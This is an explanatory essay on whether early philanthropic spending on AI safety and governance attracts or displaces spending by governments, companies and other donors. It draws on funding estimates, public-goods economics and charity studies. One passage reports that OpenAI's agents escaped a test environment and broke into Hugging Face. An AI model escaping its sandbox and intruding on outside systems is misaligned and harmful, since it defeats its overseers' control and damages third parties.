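# Does early spending on AI safety and governance attract outside effort or displace it?

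## What do crowding in and crowding out mean for AI safety spending?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its technical side includes alignment (getting a system to behave as its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen. AI governance is the work on laws, standards and institutions. Only part of either field concerns catastrophic risk, meaning misuse, accidents or loss of human control severe enough to kill very large numbers of people or permanently end humanity's ability to decide its own future. The debate over crowding in and crowding out is about spending on that part. It excludes research on biased hiring software or privacy, although the boundary is unclear and spending totals depend heavily on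 where one draws it.

A few wealthy donors paid for much of the early work. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, about a decade ago, and their foundation, Good Ventures, put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Good Ventures' main adviser, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Early funders are donors like these, who paid before governments and companies did so at scale. Outside effort is the money, staff and attention that governments, universities, companies and other donors put into the same problem. The two can be hard to separate. For example, OpenAI received an early grant but has since grown into one of the largest frontier developers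 (companies that train the most capable models), and its safety staff now count as outside effort.

Crowding in happens when one party's spending causes others to spend more on the same problem than they would have without it (the counterfactual), and crowding out happens when it causes them to spend less. Suppose a foundation pays a university lab to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. A ministry that reads the results might respond by setting up a larger testing programme of its own. It might also conclude that the problem is already being dealt with and put its money elsewhere.

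A single number can express both the direction and the size of the effect. The response rate, r, is the change in outside spending that one extra dollar from an early funder causes. Total spending then changes by the dollar plus the response, which is 1 + r:

- r = −1: outside funders cut a dollar for every dollar that arrives, and the total stays where it was.
- r = 0: outside funders do not react, and the total rises by one dollar.
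- r = +0.5: outside funders add fifty cents, and the total rises by $1.50.

The value of r can fall below −1. For example, a small grant that persuaded a government to drop a large programme would leave the problem with less money than before. The value also depends on the grant and the period measured, so a grant that draws in nothing over two years may draw in a great deal over ten.

Grantmakers use "leverage" for outside money that a grant causes to go to the problem, which means a positive r. They use "funging" (from "fungible") for cases where a grant pays for something another funder would have paid for, which frees that funder's money for other uses. How much funging matters depends on those uses. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source,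 so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. For the grantee, that is an r of about +1. For the whole field, r is also about +1 if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar outside AI safety, but zero if the dollar would have gone to another safety grant.

The response rate also bears on neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Many donors treat neglectedness as a sign that extra resources will do much good, since the first people to work on a problem can make the easiest gains. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for climate risk ($9–15 billion in 2023) was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. But if governments or companies were about to fill the gap, AI safety was less neglected than its budget implied. People also dispute how far neglectedness can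 guide donors at all.

### Money, people and attention

The arithmetic of 1 + r suits money best. People and attention respond as well, and they need not move in step with dollars.

Spending on AI safety can displace outside effort by hiring people who already work on the problem. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes grants large enough to let grantees pay higher salaries and compete for top talent, and a scheme called Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the best candidates work at frontier AI companies. If a researcher leaves a company's safety team to start one of these organisations and the company does not replace her, spending on the problem goes up but the number of people working on it stays the same.

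Funders are short of experienced staff too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years. It says that most of this money is waiting on a very small number of advisers who can vet projects, and that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. The post is a recruitment notice, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, and one commenter replied that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million immediately. But if the post is even roughly right, the field loses less when a dollar is displaced than when an experienced grantmaker is.

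Legislators have limited time, so attention to AI takes time from other issues, but this shift doesn't appear in any budget. Attention can also increase within a week, while training researchers and building institutions takes longer.

### Who has paid, and how much

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central charity in the movement to find where donations do the most good, estimated total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it used Open Philanthropy's grants database and counted only money from within that movement. Stephen McAleese, who compiled both figures, later estimated 2023 spending by type of funder, excluding work on fairness, privacy and jobs.

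By his count, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, SFF about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, about $4 million. For companies, he multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads. The four companies he looked at (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture) had between 25 and 95 safety staff in total, which gave about $32 million, with a range of $19–54 million. University spending was harder to estimate, with figures from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much related research he included. He settled on about $1 million in a normal year, plus $10 million in 2023 from a US National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that programme's money, so some early-funder spending is also counted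 as outside effort. The UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

The best count of philanthropy for 2025 is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a funder-by-funder digest from 2026. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one listed funder gives to another. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, based on its public grants, while Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). The bulletin lists $35 million for SFF, which appears to be the fund's whole 2025 round and not only its AI grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorts the 89 recommended organisations based on a look through their websites, puts the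 round at $34 million and AI's share at 86%, or about $29 million.

Figures for companies and governments are much less reliable. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates 2025 spending at $400–700 million inside frontier AI companies, $100–200 million from governments and $50–100 million in universities. It also puts philanthropy at $150–250 million, which cannot be right if Coefficient alone committed $351 million, so its other ranges may be wrong too. Replacing its philanthropy range with the bulletin's $550 million raises the 2025 total to $1.1–1.55 billion.

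| Year | Philanthropy | Companies | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m (whole field) | – | – | – |
| 2019 | about $40m | – | – | – |
| 2023 | about $80m | about $32m | £100m (UK announcement) | about $11m |
| 2025 | about $550m | $400–700m | $100–200m | $50–100m |
| 2026 | about $1.8bn (expected) | – | – | – |

The McAleese and wiki estimates in the company column cover different work, so they do not show a twentyfold rise in two years. McAleese estimated the cost of small teams working on risks from advanced AI. The wiki's range includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and also makes a chatbot pleasant enough to sell. Its government range includes military work. Headcount grew more slowly, from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to McAleese's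 later count, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* summarises. Even that count relied on his guess about what share of staff at non-technical organisations worked on safety, as he told a critic in the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

The 2026 figure should also be read with caution. More than half of it is from Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion, but money is committed before it is spent. For example, Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for the data organisation Epoch AI over three. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the organisation's giving across all causes at $2 billion this year, with about half going to global health charities. Adding the AI and biosecurity money to that half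 brings the total above $2 billion, so the published figures probably mix commitments with payments. Another $250 million of the 2026 figure is the bulletin's guess for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Even with a generous discount, the increase is large. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, found that Moskovitz, Tallinn and two cryptocurrency billionaires had together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI over the years (Fortune, 2025). Philanthropists may now commit more than that in a single year.

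### Why growth does not prove crowding in

Outside spending rose after early funders began spending, but that sequence is consistent with almost any value of r. Suppose early funders add $500 million and outside spending by governments and companies rises by $700 million. If outside spending would have risen by $700 million without the early funders, r is zero. If it would have risen by only $200 million, r is +1. If it would have risen by $900 million, r is −0.4, meaning that early funding crowded out $200 million even though outside spending rose.

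The obvious rival explanation is that events in AI, which no grant produced, drew in outside effort. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. The pollster David Shor, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

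Early money did affect what happened next, though. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing grantee of early funders, used to struggle to get lawmakers' time. After the resignation, a meeting he had planned with one member of Congress drew about six. Redwood, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI called in to investigate its agents, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Events created the demand, and philanthropy had paid for people who could meet it, so both deserve some credit, but a chart can't show how much each deserves. Funding records are also too little to support the opposite accusation, made by David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI at the time. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research in arguing that donors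 had manufactured public distrust of AI. He was in effect claiming that attention responds very strongly to donors' money, and a map of who funded whom cannot establish that.

Rising AI valuations also increase both what donors can spend on AI safety and the effort others put into it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, since moved into a non-profit vehicle, was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put them at $112 billion at the company's stock-market debut later that year. The same boom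 gives companies more money to spend on safety and governments more reason to worry about AI.

Early spending can also rise because people expect outside spending to follow. Jeff Kaufman, who works on pathogen detection, argued in late 2025 that if a lot of Anthropic money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own dollars were worth more now, and he said he would probably give accordingly. Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster include preparing organisations to use a possible wave of new philanthropy. In both cases, early spending would come before outside spending, as crowding in predicts, even if it had attracted none of that later money.

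The signs are mixed on whether other philanthropists have followed the early funders. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that the money Coefficient directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. But the *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. If early funding strongly attracted other donors, more new ones should have appeared by now, although many of the likeliest, Anthropic's employees, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

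## Why would one funder's spending change what others spend?

When Anthropic's employees can give away their shares, they will have to decide whether AI safety still needs their money. Some may conclude that other funders are already spending enough, and some that the field now has organisations worth funding. Economists have models of both reactions. Most of these models start from the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, no matter who paid for it. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is one example.

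### Funders who care only about the total

Suppose a funder has an income of 100, which it splits between its own use and a shared problem. Its utility (the economist's measure of how well off it is) is:

0.7 ln(own use) + 0.3 ln(total effort)

Total effort is everyone's combined spending on the problem. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The funder does best when the last unit it keeps is worth as much to it as the last unit it gives, which happens when 0.7 ÷ own use equals 0.3 ÷ total effort. If no one else spends, it gives 30 and keeps 70.

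Now an outsider gives 10 to the problem. Counting that gift, 110 is available, and the funder wants 30% of it, or 33, to go to the problem. The outsider already gave 10, so the funder gives 23, which is 7 less than before. Total effort rises by only 3. If the outsider is a foundation and the funder is a government ministry, the response rate r is −0.7.

The result changes if the 10 comes from the funder itself. Suppose a government taxes the funder 10 and spends the money on the problem. The funder's income falls to 90, but that plus the government's 10 is still 100, so the funder still wants a total of 30. It cuts its gift from 30 to 20, and total effort does not change. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, call a donor's own income plus what others give its "social income". A pure altruist, meaning a funder that cares only about what it keeps for its own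 use and the total spent on the problem, responds only to social income.

Early AI safety grants are closer to the first case, because a foundation's money doesn't come out of a ministry's budget (tax relief on donations aside). But the figure of −0.7 assumes that the funder would spend 30% of any extra money on the problem, and displacement is greater when that share is smaller. A ministry that would spend only 1% of extra money on AI safety would cut its own programme by 9.9 when a foundation added 10. Governments and large companies spend a tiny share of their budgets on AI safety, so if they were pure altruists, nearly every dollar of early funding would displace one of theirs once they had programmes to cut. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that field studies of charities found far less displacement than any reasonable income effect could explain, so the model is probably missing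 something, at least for ordinary donors.

### The neutrality result and its assumptions

When the model has several funders, moving income from one to another can leave total giving unchanged. Suppose two funders have the utility above and an income of 100 each. Each wants total giving to equal 30% of the sum of its own income and the other's gift, so each gives about 17.6, for a total of 35.3. If 10 of income then moves from the first funder to the second, the first gives 7.6 and the second gives 27.6. The total is still 35.3, and each funder keeps as much for itself as before.

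Warr proved this neutrality result in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) gives a short proof. Each contributor's income plus what the others give must equal the amount of resources at which that contributor would want the actual total of contributions. Adding these conditions up for all contributors gives an equation that includes their combined income but not their individual incomes, so the total doesn't depend on how the income is divided among them. In the example, the equation is 200 + total = 2 × total ÷ 0.3, which gives a total of 35.3.

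Several assumptions are doing the work here:

- Funders care about the total and get nothing extra from their own gift.
- Each funder knows what the others give and treats it as fixed.
- A dollar from one funder does the same job as a dollar from another.
- Income moves only between funders who already give, and none of them loses more than its gift.
- Funders ignore any effect of their gifts on prices.

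The fourth assumption fails if 20 moves between the two funders instead of 10, because the first cannot cut its gift far enough and stops giving. The second then gives 36 by itself, slightly more than the old total. On the last assumption, *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a summary from the research centre CIRANO, reports that neutrality fails once contributors take account of how their gifts change relative prices. A foundation large enough to push up researchers' salaries would have reason to take account of this. The knowledge assumption also matters, since Barbieri and Malueg show that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one when contributors have private information.

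In a young field, crowding out depends most on who already gives. A government that spends nothing on catastrophic AI risk has no spending to cut, but early grants could still have kept it from starting. In the worked example, a funder with an income of 100 gives nothing once others spend about 43, because 30% of 143 is slightly less than 43. Crowding out of this kind would delay a government programme, perhaps by three years, or prevent it altogether, and would not show up in any budget.

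Having few funders affects displacement in two opposite ways. In the model, an outsider's gift of 10 raises the total by 3 if one funder reacts, by 1.8 if two do and by only 0.4 if ten do, since each of them cuts its own gift. Having few funders therefore reduces displacement. But the model also assumes that funders know what others are doing. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a review of the theory by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, cites evidence that ordinary donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives, which weakens their reaction. The main AI safety donors know a good deal about each other, and a public bulletin lists their budgets, so they are better placed than most donors to offset one another's grants.

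Displacement also depends on the form of the gift. Suppose the outsider gives one unit for every three that the funder gives, instead of a fixed 10. With this utility function, the funder still gives 30, because the match increases what each unit buys but doesn't change the share of its budget that the funder wants to spend. The outsider pays 10, as before, but the total is 40 instead of 33. An early funder that offers to pay a fixed share of a joint programme with a government agency is therefore less likely to displace the agency's money than one that pays for a similar programme alone. This depends on the agency believing that the funder would withhold its share if the agency didn't contribute.

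### Giving for its own sake

In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed that donors also get a "warm glow", a private benefit from the amount they give themselves. Adding this to the example splits the weight on total effort, so utility becomes 0.7 ln(own use) + 0.2 ln(total effort) + 0.1 ln(own gift). The funder still gives 30 alone. When an outsider adds 10, the funder now cuts its gift by about 4.1 instead of 7, and the total rises by 5.9. If the 10 comes from taxing the funder, the funder cuts its gift by 7.1 instead of 10. Neutrality no longer holds, because the outsider's money can't replace the satisfaction the funder gets from giving.

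The effect also depends on how much others already give. If outsiders in this example already spend 100, another 10 from them reduces the funder's gift by only about 0.25, because by then the funder gives mostly for the warm glow, which the outsiders' money doesn't affect. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this prediction by letting people donate towards books for a child whose house had burned. Displacement fell from 97% to 82% when the experimenters' contribution was high rather than low. The drop supports the warm-glow model, although the warm-glow motive was weak, with an average weight less than a twentieth of the weight on altruism.

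De Wit and colleagues complain that economists use "warm glow" as a catch-all for habit, reputation, duty and guilt. Institutions could have similar motives. A minister gets credit for opening a national AI safety institute but not for a foundation's grant to a university, so a government might want its own institute however much philanthropists spend. A company that wants customers to see it as careful has a similar reason to keep its own safety team. In both cases, the private benefit weakens displacement.

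Many early funders are probably closer to pure altruists. They try to give where an extra dollar does the most good, so they should move on when others fill a gap. Kaufman's plan to give before the Anthropic money arrives fits the basic model. If so, outside effort is more likely to displace early funders' spending than the reverse. A government that enters the field may cause a foundation to leave, even if the foundation's earlier spending did not deter the government.

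### Thresholds and seed money

In the models so far, every dollar does some good. But some projects are useless until they reach a minimum size. Suppose a group wants to open a laboratory to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it needs $10 million for staff, computers and secure premises to start testing. Three outside funders would each pay up to $4 million if the laboratory opened, so together they could cover the cost. But if each expects the other two to give nothing, all three will keep their money, because $4 million alone would not open the laboratory.

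An early grant of $2 million leaves $8 million to raise, which is still too much for any one of the three, so the deadlock can continue. A grant of $6 million leaves $4 million, which any of them would pay. The laboratory opens, outside spending rises from zero to $4 million, and r is about +0.67. A grant of $10 million also opens the laboratory but attracts no outside money, so r is zero.

All of these values hold only if the three funders would otherwise have stayed deadlocked. If they would have agreed to pay the $10 million themselves, the $6 million grant cut outside spending from $10 million to $4 million, and r is −1. The laboratory's accounts would show $6 million from the early funder and $4 million from outside in both cases, so early funders who cite the $4 million as leverage are assuming that the others would have stayed deadlocked.

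Andreoni developed the general version of this argument in 1998. In *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an overview for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, he explains that if no single donor can cover the fixed costs, nobody giving is always a possible outcome, and that a large first gift can rule it out. He reports a fundraisers' rule of thumb that a capital campaign (one that pays for a building or an expansion) should collect about 30% of its goal from a few large donors before it is announced.

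List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the theory on a real campaign for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households in six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. They also promised half the groups a refund if the campaign missed its target. The two groups at 10% gave $581 in total, the two at 33% gave $1,668, and the two at 67% gave $3,260. More people gave at the higher levels, and the average gift rose from about $15 to about $40.

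For each computer, $1,700 more in seed money came with about $1,340 more in donations, an r of roughly +0.8. List and Lucking-Reiley expect this large effect to reverse as seed money approaches the computer's full price, since donors would have little left to pay for.

The detailed results fit the threshold theory less well than the main result does. The theory predicts that donations will jump from nothing to the full price, but they rose steadily, and people gave even when their group was far from the target. A bigger problem for the theory is that seed money worked about as well with a refund as without one. Donors who will get their money back if the campaign fails have no reason to fear wasting it, so the refund should have ended the deadlock and left seed money with no effect. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore suggest that donors may have read the seed money as a sign that the centre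 was worth supporting.

For AI safety, thresholds should matter most for testing laboratories, large computing clusters and new institutes, and least for a grant to one researcher. Having few funders makes deadlock less likely, since a few people can usually reach agreement in a meeting. Deadlock is also less likely than it was ten years ago because Coefficient Giving could now pay the start-up costs of almost any non-profit in the field. That gets projects started, but it gives outside funders less reason to contribute. Some grantees have partly restored that reason by limiting any one funder's share of their budget.

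### Signals of quality

A funder that cannot judge an organisation can look at who else has funded it. In a model by Lise Vesterlund, a donor who is unsure of a charity's quality can infer from an earlier donor's gift that the charity is good. Suppose a ministry thinks half of new AI safety groups do useful work, and it will fund a group only if it is at least 70% sure the group is useful. A better-informed foundation backs 90% of the useful groups and 30% of the others. Out of 100 groups, it backs 45 useful ones and 15 others, so a group with its grant has a 75% chance of being useful. The ministry will fund the groups with that grant, though it would have funded none of the 100 without the foundation.

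If the foundation is less selective and backs 80% of the others, its grants go to 45 useful groups and 40 others. Each funded group then has only a 53% chance of being useful, so the ministry does not fund them. But a selective foundation would make it harder for a useful group that it misjudged to raise money elsewhere, because the groups it turned down in the first case have only a 12.5% chance of being useful.

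Evidence from charities supports the idea that one funder's gift can signal quality to others. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2018) found that a matching grant from the Gates Foundation raised more than one from an anonymous donor. The difference was largest among people who had previously given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported, and who therefore had the most reason to trust its judgement. Large donors respond to such signals as well. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List) found, in an experiment on more than 5,000 wealthy donors, that signals of a programme's quality influenced how much they gave, often after a longer delay than with small donors. Signals can also pass between governments and private donors. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*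 (Heutel) found strong evidence in US non-profits' tax returns that government grants attract private gifts. According to de Wit and colleagues, Heutel's later work found a stronger positive link between the two for younger charities, which the public knows less about.

Grants should be a strong signal of quality in AI safety, because most organisations are young, few officials can assess their research, and success would mean that a catastrophe did not happen, which is hard to credit to anyone. But outsiders also have to trust the funder. An official who thinks a foundation funds people who already share its views will learn little about their competence from its grants, and someone who agrees with Sacks that donors manufactured public distrust of AI may count a grant against the recipient. Grants also do less to distinguish good groups from bad ones if one foundation supports most of the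 field.

A signal about an organisation can also bring it more money without increasing funding for the whole field. A ministry with a fixed AI safety budget might respond to the foundation's signal by moving money to that organisation from another group. The organisation would see crowding in, but the field's total would stay the same. The total rises only if outsiders conclude from the signal that the problem itself deserves more money, or that there are now good ways to spend it.

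### Building capacity for later money

Early grants can also raise outside spending by training people and building organisations that later funders will need, even if those funders learn nothing new from the grants. Suppose a ministry would like to spend 30 on AI safety research, but there are only enough trained researchers for it to spend 12. An early funder spends 4 on a training programme, which produces enough new researchers for the ministry to spend 20. Outside spending rises by 8, for an r of +2. Measured over the first two years, while the trainees are still learning, r would appear to be zero.

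However, more capacity does not always attract more money. In the worked example, the funder gives 30% of its resources to the problem. If a training programme doubled what each of those dollars achieved, the funder would still give 30%, because with logarithmic utility, doubling the results adds the same amount of utility whatever the size of the gift. The money would do twice as much useful work, but r would be zero because the funder's spending would not change. Capacity raises outside spending when a shortage of people or organisations was stopping outsiders from spending as much as they wanted, or when better opportunities make them want to spend more.

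Organisations can also use the money they have to raise more. De Wit and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which seeking new funders takes staff and money, so well-funded groups pull ahead and poorly funded ones decline. The sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect in scientists' careers, where one grant leads to another. In this way, an early grant can bring in outside money for years after it ends, although some of that money may have otherwise gone to rival groups.

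Early spending can help outside funders by building capacity they can use later, such as trained researchers. Redwood's investigation for OpenAI is one example. This effect is stronger in AI safety than in an established field such as cancer research because experienced people are scarce. But the new capacity helps outside funders only if it is still available when they arrive. If foundations train 50 researchers and then hire all 50, a ministry has no more people to recruit than before, and if they hire 60, it has fewer.

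### Recipients who ask for less

Outside money can also fall because a charity stops asking for it, even if no outside funder has changed its mind. Andreoni distinguishes capital campaigns from continuing campaigns, which pay a charity's ordinary bills. In a continuing campaign, managers tend to set a target for the year and stop when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would still bring in more than a dollar. Suppose an AI safety group needs $10 million a year and has been getting $4 million from a foundation and $6 million from others. If the foundation raises its grant to $7 million, the group stops asking others once it has raised $3 million from them. Outside money has fallen by $3 million, so r is −1, as in the tax example, but here the outside donors haven't reasoned about totals.

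Andreoni and Abigail Payne attribute most of the crowding out they measured among US charities to this drop in fundraising. Watchdogs that judge charities by how little they spend on fundraising may make the drop worse.

Large grants from a few funders strengthen this effect in AI safety. A research group with several years of secure foundation funding has little reason to spend months applying to a government agency, particularly if the agency wants detailed reports and the foundation doesn't. But a group that depends on one foundation is in danger if the foundation changes its priorities, and managers who worry about that will keep looking for other money. The foundation can also counter this effect by paying for fundraising staff or by making part of a grant depend on outside support. Neither measure helps when an official reads about the foundation's grants and decides that the ministry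 needn't act.

### Officials who treat the problem as covered

In Heutel's model, governments can react to private donations, and donors can react to government grants. His estimates suggest that private money reduces government grants, but they are not statistically significant. De Wit and colleagues cite stronger evidence from US higher education, where private gifts reduced state support. One explanation is that the gifts let politicians move tax money to things that win more votes. An official may do this without believing that the problem is solved, as long as she expects less blame for neglecting it.

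Whether early private funding displaces government spending depends on whether governments would otherwise have acted. Burton Weisbrod argued in 1977 that democratic governments provide what the median voter wants, while non-profits serve minorities who want more. On this theory, displacement may have been least likely when the field was smallest, because few voters had heard of catastrophic AI risk and there was little government money to displace. Displacement becomes more likely as voters start to care and officials look for reasons to build a programme or avoid one.

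Officials also have to believe that private work can replace their own. That is plausible for basic research or a fellowship programme. It is much less plausible for inspections that companies must accept, since no foundation can force a company to admit inspectors, or for tests that rely on classified information about weapons. Private research may even make government inspections more useful by showing inspectors what to look for. Funders often give advocacy grants to get governments to do more.

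Safety work that prevents visible failures could also delay government action, if officials spend in response to such failures. Companies watch their competitors as well as the problem itself, so a grant that changes one developer's safety spending may also change another's.

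## What happens to donations when governments fund charities?

Economists have tested these ideas most often on charities, by asking whether private donors give less when a government gives more. The order was reversed in AI safety, where private donors paid first and governments came later. For charities, an r of −0.5 means private donations fall by fifty cents for each extra dollar of government money.

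The effect is hard to measure because governments and donors often give for the same reasons. After a hurricane, both give more to disaster relief, so a simple comparison would suggest that government grants attract donations even if they displace some. Alarming events in AI create the same difficulty when comparing philanthropic and government spending on safety.

### Fewer gifts or fewer requests

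Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns to follow 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002. Most of the charities provided social services such as housing, food or job training. Each year, the average charity received about $905,000 in government grants and $787,000 in private donations, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

In a simple comparison, each extra dollar of grants came with about 2.5 cents more in donations. To remove the influence of factors that affect both grants and donations, Andreoni and Payne used an instrument, which is something that changes a charity's grants but has no other effect on its donations. They chose the seniority of each state's members of Congress, because long-serving members may have more influence over where federal money goes. Using only the part of each charity's grants that seniority could predict, they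 estimated that an extra dollar of grants reduced donations by about 76 cents.

Andreoni and Payne's 2010 working paper put the figure at 72%, and the published version gives 73%, 75% and 76% in different places. These differences matter little, because the 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from about 18% to 134%.

A grant can reduce donations because donors learn of it and give less, or because the charity asks them less often. To separate the two effects, Andreoni and Payne estimated how much a grant reduced fundraising and how much each dollar of fundraising brought in. They needed a separate instrument for the second estimate because a popular charity may both raise money easily and spend a lot on fundraising. They used each charity's debts and its spending on rent and utilities, reasoning that a charity under financial pressure fundraises more, while its donors rarely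 see the accounts in time to react.

They found that a $1,000 grant reduced fundraising spending by $141, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64. The charity therefore lost about $800 in donations by fundraising less. But its donations fell by only $757, so donors must have given about $40 more in response to the grant. After adding the grant and the $141 saved on fundraising, and subtracting the lost donations, the charity had about $385 more for its services. By these estimates, a charity that had kept up its fundraising would not have lost donations.

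The instrument for grants is the weakest part of the study. Charities received less grant money when their state's members of Congress had more seniority, although one might expect senior members to bring in more. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may direct money to programmes that pay individuals or provide services directly. The link between seniority and grants was also fairly weak, with an F-statistic (a measure of an instrument's strength) of 7.1, when economists usually look for at least 10. However, Andreoni and Payne used a method suited to weak instruments, and two other methods gave almost the same answer.

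The estimate of total crowding out also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gave estimates of 55–77%. Adding environmental or youth charities raised the estimate to about 125%, mostly because of conservation groups and boys' and girls' clubs. The share of crowding out due to reduced fundraising was more stable, at 72% or more in every version. But Andreoni and Payne had excluded charities that never reported any fundraising, because they had none to cut, so the result applies to charities that raise money.

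Their other studies also suggest that changes in fundraising contribute to crowding out. In 2003 they found that a $1,000 grant reduced fundraising spending by $265 at arts organisations and $54 at social service organisations. They later studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities over more than 15 years. Andreoni's overview for the NBER reports that crowding out was close to 100%, and that changes in fundraising accounted for 64% of it. People who gave directly to these charities gave more after a government grant. The loss in individual giving came entirely from fundraising events such as gala dinners.

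Few AI safety groups depend on fundraising events. Their equivalent of cancelling one would be dropping an application to a government agency, and the charity studies can't show how readily they do that. The studies do suggest that an early funder should ask what a grantee will stop doing once it has the money, as well as how other funders will react.

### When a grant pays for something new

Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications that charities made to the UK's National Lottery between 2002 and 2005 for grants of over £60,000. A panel of citizens scored each application and then met to choose the winners, and sometimes a charity won even though a similar one had a slightly higher score. The researchers compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed after the decision, which avoided the need for an instrument.

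The total income of charities that won grants rose and stayed higher well beyond the year of the award. If each pound of grant had displaced a pound from elsewhere, total income would not have changed, so the result rules out full crowding out. Andreoni says the data point to crowding in, especially among charities with incomes below £1 million. IZA's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review from a network of labour economists, instead describes small crowding-in effects among medium-sized charities. It adds that the awards weren't random, but that winning was unrelated to earlier changes in charities' incomes.

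The type of grant may explain why this result differs from the American one. Lottery applicants usually sought money for a distinct activity that extended their existing work. A charity that wins such a grant still has to pay its ordinary bills, so it has less reason to stop fundraising, and it has something new to show donors. If so, early money that starts a new AI safety programme should displace less than early money that covers a group's existing budget.

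All of these studies measure money going to a charity, not to a cause. Andreoni and Payne point out that some fundraising only moves donations from one charity to another, though they knew of no estimate of how much. Suppose a $1,000 grant costs a food bank $757 in donations, but donors give half of that $757 to other food banks. Then r is −0.76 for the food bank but only about −0.38 for hunger relief as a whole. The lottery result could be biased in the opposite direction. If donors moved their money from losing charities to winning ones, the winners would show crowding in even though total donations hadn't changed.

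### Why the averages are close to zero

*Government support and charitable donations*, a 2017 meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates were negative, meaning that more government support went with lower private donations, and one-third were positive. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private donations on average, but in other data it was associated with 6 cents more. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Lu, covered 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no correlation between grants and donations.

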